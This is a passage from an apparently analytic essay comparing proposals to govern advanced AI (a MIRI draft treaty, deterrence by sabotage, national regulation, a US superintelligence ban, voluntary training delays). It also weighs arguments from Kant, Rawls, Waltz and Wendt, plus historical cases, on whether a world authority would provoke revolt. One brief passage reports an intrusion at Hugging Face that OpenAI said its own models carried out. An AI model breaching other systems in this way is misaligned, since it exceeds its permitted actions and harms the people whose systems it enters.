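In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that this approach needs security at the leading projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists out, but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. They rate its risk of war as high, and that of an internationally agreed halt as low. These ratings are their own judgements, and the halt they prefer also allows for air strikes as a last resort. But they are right that sabotage without a common rule leaves each government to decide alone what counts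 as a dangerous project. A government that guesses wrong could attack a harmless project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

The two plans are more similar than they seem. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium that has no inspectors and no force to back it, and the later MIRI draft provides for both. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether Washington and Beijing could agree on rules before they start threatening each other's data centres.

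### National rules, bans and voluntary delays

Lighter schemes leave enforcement to national governments and try to make their standards similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory risk assessments and for testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and regulators could block the training or release of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Such rules would not directly penalise a country that declined to adopt them, although other countries could refuse to sell it chips or import its products.

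Governments also have to act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the progress of AI models, which went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Some American politicians want to go much further. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". American diplomats would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, using export controls among other tools. Axios reported at the time that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.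 In November, after the midterm elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, a pause and a moratorium on data centres, Common Dreams reported. He had introduced a separate bill for that moratorium in March (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The American bill's ban defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches human performance across a "broad range" of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The MIRI draft uses the word only for an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the American bill might cover systems that companies already have, but it would still bind only people and companies under American law.

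Companies can also slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and *alignment* (getting a model to behave as people intend). WSOC-TV reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to harm the company much.

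A longer delay would be harder to sustain alone. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that companies face much the same problem as Tännsjö's states. A company that slows down by itself may fall behind. More than 1,100 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, the letter warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down deliberately. Voluntary gestures also may not reassure rivals abroad. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's initiative as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position, and says that a pause would need both the United States and China.

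| Proposal | Who is monitored | Who enforces | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Owners of large chip clusters, chip makers, AI researchers | National agencies, with American and Chinese inspectors; any member in an emergency | No chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Rivals' largest AI projects; buyers of advanced chips | Each great power for itself | Sabotage if it seeks dominance; no chips if others consider it a rogue state |
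| National rules (Amodei) | AI companies and their most capable models | National regulators and licensed testers | Nothing directly; others may restrict trade |
| American ban (Sanders and Casar) | Developers under American law | A new federal agency | Diplomatic pressure and export controls |
| Voluntary delay | The company itself | The company itself | Not applicable |

### How monitoring spreads

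Any limit on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 after five years. It would no longer be covered by the draft's ban on training above 10^24 operations after a little more than four years.

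The factor of three may well be too low, because it comes from an estimate published in March 2024, before AI did much of the research. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup. It measured what models could do rather than the operations needed to train them, so its estimate does not give a new value for *r*. But if training efficiency also improved twice as fast, the yearly factor would be nine.

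The table shows what that would mean for someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered. It uses the same assumptions about chip speed as Scher and colleagues, and ignores memory limits. At the start, training the 10^26 model on such a cluster would take about 200 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
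| 2 times | 3 × 10^24 | About 6 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | About 10 months |
| 9 times | 2 × 10^21 | About 30 hours |

Progress is also uneven. One invention, the *transformer* design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The head of the coalition's technical body could respond by immediately lowering the thresholds for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. Each reduction would bring smaller computers and more owners under inspection.

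To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Members would ban work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Medical AI and other narrow applications would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, a number that a few governments could manage. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. The American government has long treated some nuclear research as secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

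So an authority that leaves research unrestricted has to monitor more and more computers, while one that restricts research has to monitor people and what they write. Restricting research probably affects far fewer people, but more deeply, and scientists are well placed to object.

Limits on training cannot stop people from using open-weight models that developers have already published for anyone to download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of their weights were public. The MIRI draft accepts that people will keep using these models and tries only to prevent major improvements to them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models that are as good as expert virologists. Enforcing the ban would not require searching homes or laptops, but every country with a capable developer would have to comply.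 If one developer published such a model, the authority would have to look for individual users, the task for which Bostrom imagined the Panopticon.

Existing models may also become dangerous without any further training. The draft is based on the assumption, made in August 2025, that running the models of that time could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings make that assumption look out of date. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once models can speed it up, governments must control how people use chips as well as how they train models, and that this requires more invasive inspection. An agreement that might have been enough in 2025 could therefore need considerably more power now.

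### What better defences could do

Defensive technology could reduce the need for global control. Barnett and Scher discuss *defensive acceleration*, a proposal by the programmer Vitalik Buterin to invest heavily in technologies that protect against attack. Its great advantage is that nobody has to wait for a treaty. A hospital can repair its software, a city can improve the ventilation in its schools, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make known pathogens. Measures such as better ventilation are also unlikely to provoke rebellion. And because different defenders will make different mistakes, they are less likely to fail everywhere at once than a single authority that is mistaken or corrupt.

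The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, since it suggests that an alert victim can sometimes notice what a developer has missed. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

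Barnett and Scher share Bostrom's doubts about relying on protective technology, mainly with biological weapons in mind. Scher and colleagues add that attackers might do enormous damage before the defences were ready, even if defenders eventually had the advantage. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but much weaker reasons to neglect it, since a world that could stop a pandemic quickly could be less strict about who downloads a model. Defence helps least against loss of control, because a superintelligence might find weaknesses that no defender had thought of.

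### Agreement among a few states, or a world government?

None of these proposals needs a unitary world state, and most do not need a world government. National rules and voluntary delays require no global authority. Deterrence requires only that a few powerful states can see and damage one another's AI projects. Even the MIRI plan could begin with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, which the United States and China could arrange between themselves.

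Such arrangements can mostly give a few states more time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. To keep a halt going for decades, the two countries would have to be able to coerce every other state on this one subject, which would amount to running a narrow world government.

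The global power needed could stay narrow only while dangerous AI required rare chips and large buildings. If ordinary computers were enough, each government would have to watch its own citizens, and somebody would have to compel the governments that refused. Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

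## Why did Kant, Rawls, Waltz and Wendt expect revolt?

An authority that could compel every other state, even on a single subject, would govern many people who had never agreed to it. There are four well-known arguments that a world government would be unstable, each based on a different cause. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant expected its laws to weaken, while Rawls expected peoples to fight for self-government. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought states would fight for control of the central government. Wendt expects conquered peoples to demand recognition as equals. A world government that avoided one of these dangers might still be brought down by another.

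### Kant's argument from size

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant compares two bad situations. In one, many independent states live side by side and may go to war at any time. In the other, a single power absorbs the rest and becomes a "universal monarchy". Kant prefers the separate states, for roughly these reasons:

1. If one power absorbs all the others, a single government has to rule the whole world.
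2. Laws lose force as a government's territory grows.
3. A world ruler whose laws have little force governs as a despot and stifles "the seeds of the good".
4. A "soulless despotism" of this kind falls into anarchy.

The universal monarchy would therefore end in lawlessness, and its subjects would have lost their freedom along the way.

Kant does not explain why weak laws lead to despotism or why the despotism collapses. He describes the government as decaying, but does not mention rebels or say whether anyone overthrows it. He says that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and give them pretexts for war, but he expects these differences to matter less as civilisation advances.

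The second premise was more plausible when orders travelled by horse and ship. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, concedes that Kant's doubts about governing a large territory rested on limited historical experience, and that technology can largely solve that problem. But Fang thinks Kant had a better reason to fear despotism. Kant believed that anyone who holds supreme power is tempted to abuse it, and that the best protection is a public that freely discusses the laws and opposes bad ones. People take part in such discussions mainly because the laws affect them. In a world state, many decisions would be abstract or would concern distant places, so fewer people would take part. Fang cites a review of research on local government, which found that people participate less in larger municipalities. This finding fits the argument, although a world state would be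 far larger than any municipality.

A world government would also have no rivals. Kant thought the danger of war restrains despots, because a state needs wealth to be powerful and its people cannot produce much wealth without some freedom.

This is a stronger reason to expect despotism than Kant's remark about territory, but it also implies that collapse is less likely. People who have stopped paying attention to a distant government are unlikely to revolt against it, and a ruler without foreign enemies cannot lose a foreign war.

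### Does Kant object to every world state?

Kant also wrote that reason requires a world republic and called a voluntary league of states a "negative surrogate" for it. Scholars disagree about how this fits with his warning.

Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant objects to the way a world state might come about. On her reading, the universal monarchy is an empire in which one state absorbs the others, and Kant's ideal remained a federation that states join willingly. The league was a first step that would settle some disputes peacefully, giving states time to improve their institutions until their peoples agreed on enough principles to federate.

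Kleingeld's reading depends on a difference between individuals and states. Kant holds that people with no government may force one another into a state, because even a bad legal order is better than none. But states already have laws. A stronger power that forced them into a federation might destroy rights their citizens have won, and would in any case impose a constitution those citizens had not chosen. Kant therefore says no one has the right to do this, even to help people who live under a tyrant.

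That would rule out forcing surveillance on Bostrom's well-governed democracy. Kleingeld also criticises the philosopher Thomas Carson, who suggested that the great powers could agree to create a world government and compel everyone else to join. The MIRI draft treaty would do something similar for AI alone. But on this reading Kant's objection is about rights, so it implies that a world government created by force would be wrong without giving any reason to think it would fall.

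Arthur Ripstein's *Kant and the Law of War* (2021) similarly reads the remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism by Kant. Fang replies to both scholars that a violent beginning does not make a state despotic. Kant himself thought states had usually begun in violence, and what matters is how a state governs now. In a 1793 essay, Kant also warned that universal peace might endanger freedom by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. Fang reads this as a warning about any established world state, including a republic its members had joined voluntarily.

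Fang seems to be right about the passage in *Perpetual Peace*, because Kant blames the extent of the government, and a voluntary world state would be just as large as a conquered one. But Kleingeld is right that the passage describes a fusion of states. The members of a federation would still make most of the laws, so most laws would be no more remote than they are today. The warning is therefore much weaker against a federation with a few defined powers. Kant might not have accepted this reply, since he thought local governments have only the powers the sovereign lends them, but existing federations suggest he was wrong about that.

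### Rawls's two outcomes

Rawls says in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that he is following Kant, but he changes the argument. In Kant's version despotism comes first and anarchy follows. Rawls presents them as alternatives, so his despotism might last. He gives the argument only a sentence, but the rest of the book suggests these premises:

1. Peoples want political independence, and want other peoples to respect them as equals.
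2. A world government with the normal powers of a central government would take their independence away.
3. Various regions and peoples would try to win it back.
4. The government would either be strong enough to stop them or not.

If it were strong enough, it would be a global despotism. If not, it would be a fragile empire with frequent civil strife.

Kleingeld complains that Rawls relies on Kant instead of discussing whether a world federation would be desirable. The complaint is fair, because the fourth premise assumes that peoples would keep trying to leave, when a world government might give them enough autonomy to make a war of independence seem pointless.

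Rawls accepts some coercion above the level of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would let international organisations respond to grave human rights violations with sanctions, and even intervene with force.

### Waltz on the fight for the centre

Rawls's rebels want to get away from the world government. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz expects states to fight because they want to control it:

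1. States will not entrust their security to a central agency unless it can protect them from one another.
2. The more powerful and threatening those states are, the more power the agency needs.
3. The more power it has, the more each state can gain by controlling it, and the more it can lose if a rival does.

States would therefore struggle over the agency, and even the prospect of a world government would encourage them to prepare for a world civil war.

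This could happen without any oppression, and before the government issued any orders. It is most likely among heavily armed rivals, who have the most to gain from a common authority. Waltz thought a civil war would be no better than a war between states. He pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon were within states, including China's Taiping Rebellion, which may have killed 20 million people.

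How hard states would fight depends on what the winner could do. Most countries hold elections without a civil war because the losers keep their property and can try again in a few years. Control over advanced weapons or AI is more dangerous to lose, since the winner might be able to stop the losers from ever trying again.

The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by giving the United States and China vetoes, since neither country can capture the Executive Council while the other can block it. But a council that cannot compel its two strongest members does not meet Waltz's first condition.

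### Wendt on recognition

Wendt thinks that a world government which treated its subjects unequally would break up, yet he also thinks that a world state is inevitable. Both predictions come from the same idea. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, to recognise people is to accept them as independent subjects in law, with rights that others must respect. Admiration does not count, because no state can enforce it. People want recognition for their nation as well as for themselves, since foreigners may kill them in a war merely because of the group they belong to. The argument about revolt then runs as follows:

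1. People want recognition about as much as they want physical safety, and some will die for it.
2. People who are denied it tend to support a regime half-heartedly, so their rulers have to rely on coercion, which is more expensive and less stable than legitimacy.
3. When they get the chance, they fight for recognition.
4. A conqueror who gives the conquered no standing in law denies them recognition.

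Wendt concludes that conquered peoples "will eventually try to break away". He gives the example of an Axis victory in the Second World War. Either the conquered peoples would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the Axis would have had to recognise them as equals, which would have produced a true world state.

Wendt adds an argument from Hegel that domination does not satisfy the master either. A master wants recognition, but recognition from a slave whose judgement he despises is worth little to him. This is doubtful as a prediction about rulers, since many seem to have been content with obedience.

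#### Why unequal orders last

Fear of death is one reason people put up with unequal treatment for so long. Wendt gives several others. Some people grow up believing that they do not deserve equal standing, or never imagine that someone in their position could have it. The state trains its subjects to obey of their own accord most of the time and punishes them when they do not. Even people who want a revolution may each wait for others to take the first risk. In Wendt's view, all this can keep an unequal order going for a very long time, but it does not remove the desire for recognition.

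This makes the theory hard to test. Wendt can explain a revolt as a demand for recognition, and the absence of one by saying that people have an "objective interest" in recognition that nothing has yet activated. "Eventually" also has no date. His best evidence is decolonisation. In 1945, he says, most of the world's population lived in empires that did not fully recognise them, and they later won their independence. That is an impressive record, although the war had also left several colonial powers too weak to keep their empires.

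#### Why Wendt still expects a world state

Wendt describes five stages. At first, states don't recognise one another, and any of them may conquer any other. They then accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve and war becomes more destructive, they give up war, and later promise to defend one another. Even then, a state could withdraw its promise. Recognition is secure only when a common authority can enforce it, so the last stage is a world state. Wendt guesses that a world state will form within a century of 2003, but says the theory doesn't depend on the date.

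Wendt argues that political units have tended to get larger over time. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he was writing. This trend supports the prediction that political units will merge, but many grew by conquest, so it does not show that they merge by recognising one another.

The great powers are the main obstacle, because they already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition and have little reason to accept limits. Wendt expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups, and mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda. Bostrom starts from much the same fear but proposes control, while Wendt proposes equal standing. Equal standing might satisfy a small state or a nationalist movement, but it would do nothing about the apocalyptic residual.

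Wendt therefore does not expect every world government to provoke a fatal revolt. He accepts that even a good one might temporarily fall apart, but he thinks one that recognised all its members as equals would have no built-in tendency to collapse. Bostrom's Panopticon might meet this standard if everyone wore the same tag and had the same rights against the officers who watched them. The MIRI draft is far less intrusive, but by Wendt's standard it would give Brazilians more reason to resist, because they would have neither of its two vetoes.

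### Are despotism and civil strife the only outcomes?

The philosopher Debra Satz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. Her alternatives include international federalism and a global separation of powers. Thomas Pogge would give central institutions final authority over some subjects, with the means to enforce their decisions, and give states final authority over others. Daniel Deudney's republican alternative relies on mutual restraint between states instead of a hierarchy above them.

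Rawls was describing a unified government with general powers, so none of this refutes him. But it does show that the kind of authority Bostrom or MIRI has in mind could lead to outcomes other than his two. People who already have their own courts, schools and parliament have less to gain from a war of independence.

Limiting a world government's powers does less to answer Waltz's argument. A government that left nearly everything to its members but could disarm them would still be worth fighting over, because that is the power states least want a rival to have. Limited powers also wouldn't satisfy Wendt if some members had to obey rules that others could veto.

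### Do India and China count against Kant?

India and China together contain more than a third of humanity, and each has more people than the whole world had when Kant wrote. Both are governable, so laws don't simply lose their force as a state grows.

China is the harder case for Kant because its government is authoritarian, but its laws are hardly weak and it shows no sign of falling into anarchy. India is more of a problem for Rawls because it has many languages and several large religions, yet has held together as a democracy despite long insurgencies in Kashmir and the north-east. Wendt similarly argues that citizens of large democracies already have very little individual influence on a distant government, and nobody thinks this makes those countries unstable.

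But other large countries have not held together. British India split in two at independence in 1947, with terrible violence. The Soviet Union, then the largest country by area, broke up in 1991 along the borders of its national republics. Two successes and two failures are too few to settle much, so statistics on rebellion across many countries are a better guide to the effects of size.

India and China also have foreign rivals. Their leaders can appeal to national feeling against these rivals, and the rivalry gives them a reason to govern competently. A world government would have no outsiders. Wendt suggests that it could define itself against the violent past instead, much as modern Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state. This may work while people remember the wars, but it seems less likely to inspire loyalty in their great-grandchildren.

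So Kant was probably wrong that size alone makes laws ineffective. But both countries inherited institutions and loyalties that took generations to form, and a new world government would have neither.

### How long is the long run?

How much instability in the long run matters depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that a world government has the same probability *q* of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting *T* years is then (1 − *q*)^*T*, which gives these figures:

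| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 55 percent | 13 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent | Under 1 percent |

If the government had a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it would almost certainly fall within two centuries, as Wendt's theory would predict for an unequal order. But it would have a better than even chance of lasting thirty years, which might be long enough for someone to invent a defence. Lasting that long is plausible, since the British Crown ruled India directly for almost ninety years and the Soviet Union lasted nearly seventy.

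The chance of collapse would change over time, though, and the four arguments put the danger at different times. Kant's despotism decays slowly, and Wendt's conquered peoples may wait generations for their chance. Waltz's struggle would begin as soon as states believed that a world government was coming. Rousseau had a similar worry about a federation of Europe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that only a revolution could establish one, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent "for ages". If a catastrophe is only a few years away, Kant's and Wendt's predictions matter less, but Waltz's matters more, because there would be little time to reassure rivals before asking them to give up their weapons.

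Wendt predicts only that conquered peoples will try to break away. But if the authority must never fail even once, an attempt that lasted a month might be enough to make it fail.

If the government did collapse, people would still know how to build whatever it had banned. A thirty-year halt to AI development could be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control a superintelligence. If they did not, the halt would have to continue, which would allow enough time for the revolt that Wendt expects eventually.

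## Would states accept such an authority or combine against it?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others will combine against it until they have stopped it. Modern European history fits this well, since the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to dominate the continent for long. If this pattern held everywhere, nobody could create a world government by conquest, and a superpower that tried to act as one would soon face a hostile coalition.

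### How often balancing has worked

Balance-of-power theory comes from European history, so European history alone is a poor test of it. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore looks elsewhere, using eight case studies by nine scholars. The cases cover more than 2,000 years and include the rise of Assyria, the Greek cities' resistance to Persia, the expansion of Rome, and the wars that unified ancient China. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains the design.

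They checked whether power stayed divided among two or more great states or whether one came to dominate. One state counted as dominant if it had political and military control over most of the region, so Rome qualifies even though Parthia remained independent. They also looked for alliances against the strongest state, military build-ups, and attempts to copy its innovations. This second check was generous to the theory, because states might have balanced as predicted and lost.

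Some Greek cities held off Persia, but one state repeatedly ended up dominant in other cases. Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Each threatened state would rather leave the resistance to others. Some join the likely winner for a share of the gains. States may not know which rival is the real threat, and reforms that would strengthen a state often hurt powerful people at home.

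Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that domination is most likely when the conqueror can administer what it conquers, so that each victory makes it stronger, and when no new great power can arrive from outside. Europe was lucky that Russia and then the United States could enter from its edges. If balancing failed in a system that already covered the whole planet, there would be no outside power to oppose the conqueror.

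One clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal law, so Wohlforth and colleagues say it hardly matters how they chose their eight cases. But the cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often balancing fails. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon (2009) also finds strong evidence against treating balance as the normal condition of international politics, although he thinks a weak version of the theory might survive.

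None of the states in these studies had nuclear weapons, either. The kingdoms that faced Rome needed allies, and allies are unreliable. A country with missile submarines can threaten enough destruction to deter an invader on its own. The ancient record therefore probably understates how hard it would be to subdue today's nuclear powers. It may be a better guide to what would happen to the other 180 or so countries if the nuclear powers agreed among themselves.

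### How Qin won and then fell

For more than three centuries, China's independent states made and broke alliances much as European states later did. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes how several tried to dominate the others and failed, either because coalitions stopped them or they had expanded too far. Then Qin, a fairly weak state on the western edge, began reforms in 356 BCE. Its rulers replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and extended their administration down to individual households. They gave land to registered men, taxed most of what the land produced above subsistence, and conscripted the men.

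Before the reforms, Qin started 7 percent of the wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, or 54 percent. Other states formed an alliance in response to only eight of those 51 wars, and Qin won 47 of the 51.

Hui thinks the six other main states were too busy with one another to combine against Qin. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and for decades the state of Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin. Qin's rulers also used deception. In 312 BCE they offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi, but after he did so he received only six. By 257 BCE Qin held roughly half the territory and was stronger than its six rivals together. An alliance under a single commander still defeated it ten years later, but Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the commander wanted his own king's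 throne, and the king dismissed him. Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE.

The new empire lasted about fifteen years. The First Emperor launched campaigns on several frontiers and imposed taxes, military service and forced labour on his subjects to support them. Hui argues that they had little to lose by rebelling, since obedience could also mean starvation or death. Revolts spread across the empire soon after the emperor died, rebels restored several of the kingdoms that Qin had abolished, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE.

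The usual picture of Qin's cruelty comes largely from writers who served the next dynasty, the Han, so it should be treated with some caution. A textbook from W. W. Norton calls their account biased, if not outright false. In the traditional story, the first rebels were conscripts who faced execution because rain had made them late. But Qin laws that archaeologists found in a tomb in 1975 punish late labourers with a reprimand or a fine. Soldiers bound for the frontier may have faced harsher rules, but the story is still too uncertain to base a theory of revolt on.

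The Han governed a comparable territory through many of the same institutions and lasted about four centuries, with one interruption. Their founder ruled the western half directly and gave the east to relatives and followers as subordinate kingdoms, which his successors gradually weakened, according to TheCollector's *An Overview of the Qin and Han Chinese Dynasties*. Seven of these kings rebelled in 154 BCE, and the central government defeated them within months. Soldiers did more damage than peasants when the Han collapsed. Generals put down a great revolt over taxes and famine in 184 CE, and one of them then fought the others for control of the state, according to World History Encyclopedia.

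Size alone cannot explain why Qin fell, since the Han empire was also very large. The heavier burdens and the sudden loss of local rule are more plausible causes. But we cannot tell from one pair of dynasties whether the Han lasted because they governed more gently or because Qin had already done the violent work. Hui says that Qin's bureaucracy made it much easier to put the empire back together, which fits Tännsjö's hope that people can improve a despotic government once it exists. But several years of civil war came in between, and an authority guarding against engineered plagues could not safely lapse for that long. Qin also exhausted itself partly on its frontiers, which a world government would not have.

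Qin's neighbours refused to submit but failed to stop it, while its subjects revolted and brought it down. Refusal can prevent a world government from forming, but it is weak evidence about whether one would be stable once it existed. A government that leaves an organisation it once joined is also refusing, not revolting, if the rules allow it to leave. Nearly all the modern evidence is about refusal, because there has never been a global authority to overthrow.

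### The Baruch Plan

The great powers came closest to discussing such an authority in 1946. That March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous stages of nuclear production. The committee thought inspection alone would not work, because governments that owned the plants could too easily divert material to weapons. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only once the controls were working.

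The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs first, arrange the controls later, and keep the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had the bombs and knew how to make them. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviets. The veto also mattered to Moscow because most UN members at the time sided with Washington, so the United States would in practice have decided any punishment put to a majority vote. This was the struggle over control of the centre that Waltz later described.

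In December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb by the end of August 1945, well before Baruch presented his plan, and he may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. The US Senate might not have handed American mines and factories to a foreign agency either. But the plan's failure counts against the idea that governments will accept a common authority once they understand the danger, since both governments knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

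A weaker arrangement, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, did better. Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian plants. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a good deal, but it could not have stopped a determined state. Preventing Bostrom's worst cases would require an authority able to stop such a state.

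### Russell's case for force

The philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that states would never agree to a world government without some pressure. In "The Future of Mankind", an essay in *Unpopular Essays* (1950), he predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable intervened, humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism, or would be under a single government that controlled all the major weapons. He did not think people had the statesmanship to create that government "on a basis of consent alone", so he thought force would be needed to set it up and to keep it going in its early years. He hoped that an American-led alliance might become so strong that the threat of force would be enough.

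Russell had been more specific in the late 1940s, when he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Such a threat was at least conceivable while only the United States had the bomb. Once the Soviets had one too, it might start the war it was supposed to prevent.

None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000. The world survived the century with several nuclear powers and no world government, thanks to deterrence, some arms control and probably a fair amount of luck. Russell was ready to risk a war on the belief that only a world government would save people. The century's outcome shows that such a belief can be wrong, though it doesn't show that the danger was small.

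### Why a state might strike first

Suppose states are negotiating over an authority that will eventually be able to disarm any of them. Its founders may sincerely promise to leave their rivals alone, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise once the authority is complete. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and it can cause a war between governments that would both have preferred a settlement.

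Let a government value its independence at 1. It believes that an attack now would stop the authority with probability *p*, at a cost *c* measured on the same scale. If it does nothing, it believes that the finished authority will respect its independence with probability *s*. Attacking looks better when

*p* − *c* > *s*.

If *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, the government attacks, because *p* − *c* is 0.3, which is more than *s*. It would wait if it trusted the authority enough to put *s* at 0.4. It would also wait if it expected nuclear retaliation that raised *c* to 0.9, since *p* − *c* would then be negative. *p* falls as the authority gets stronger, so a government that expects to be helpless next year has a reason to act this year. Qin conquered neighbours that waited too long to act.

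A government could attack the authority without invading, for example by sabotaging the monitoring network or hiding AI chips before the inspectors arrived. It could also rush to finish its own superintelligence, which would be a particularly bad result for an authority meant to prevent one. Secret measures like these are more likely than open war because they take fewer resources.

But great powers have often declined to strike first. American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it in the 1950 policy paper NSC-68. In 1963 and 1964 they considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it. So the inequality describes a motive but doesn't measure how often governments act on it. It also suggests a remedy, which is to raise *s* by giving rivals vetoes and building the authority in small steps, but an authority with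 more vetoes is less able to act in an emergency.

### Zürn on authority and legitimacy

States that agree to an institution may still turn against it later. The German political scientist Michael Zürn offers an explanation in *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018):

1. International bodies have gained authority. Some can take decisions that individual members oppose, and others issue expert judgements that governments find hard to ignore.
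2. The more authority a body has, the more it has to justify itself, to the public as well as to governments.
3. Most of these bodies rely on their expertise to justify what they do. This is often not enough when their decisions create winners and losers, and when their rules favour powerful states.
4. If the justification does not keep up with the authority, opposition grows. Parties and protest movements turn the body into a political issue, while dissatisfied states weaken it or set up rivals to it.
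5. The body then either reforms and wins broader support, or declines.

The theory predicts opposition to any institution whose powers grow faster than its support, which would include almost any authority set up in a hurry to prevent a catastrophe. But it allows for recovery, so it does not imply that collapse is inevitable.

### The World Health Organization

The recent disputes over the World Health Organization (WHO) are a reasonable test. In June 2024 its members amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to disease outbreaks. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. In May 2025 the members adopted a separate pandemic agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions.

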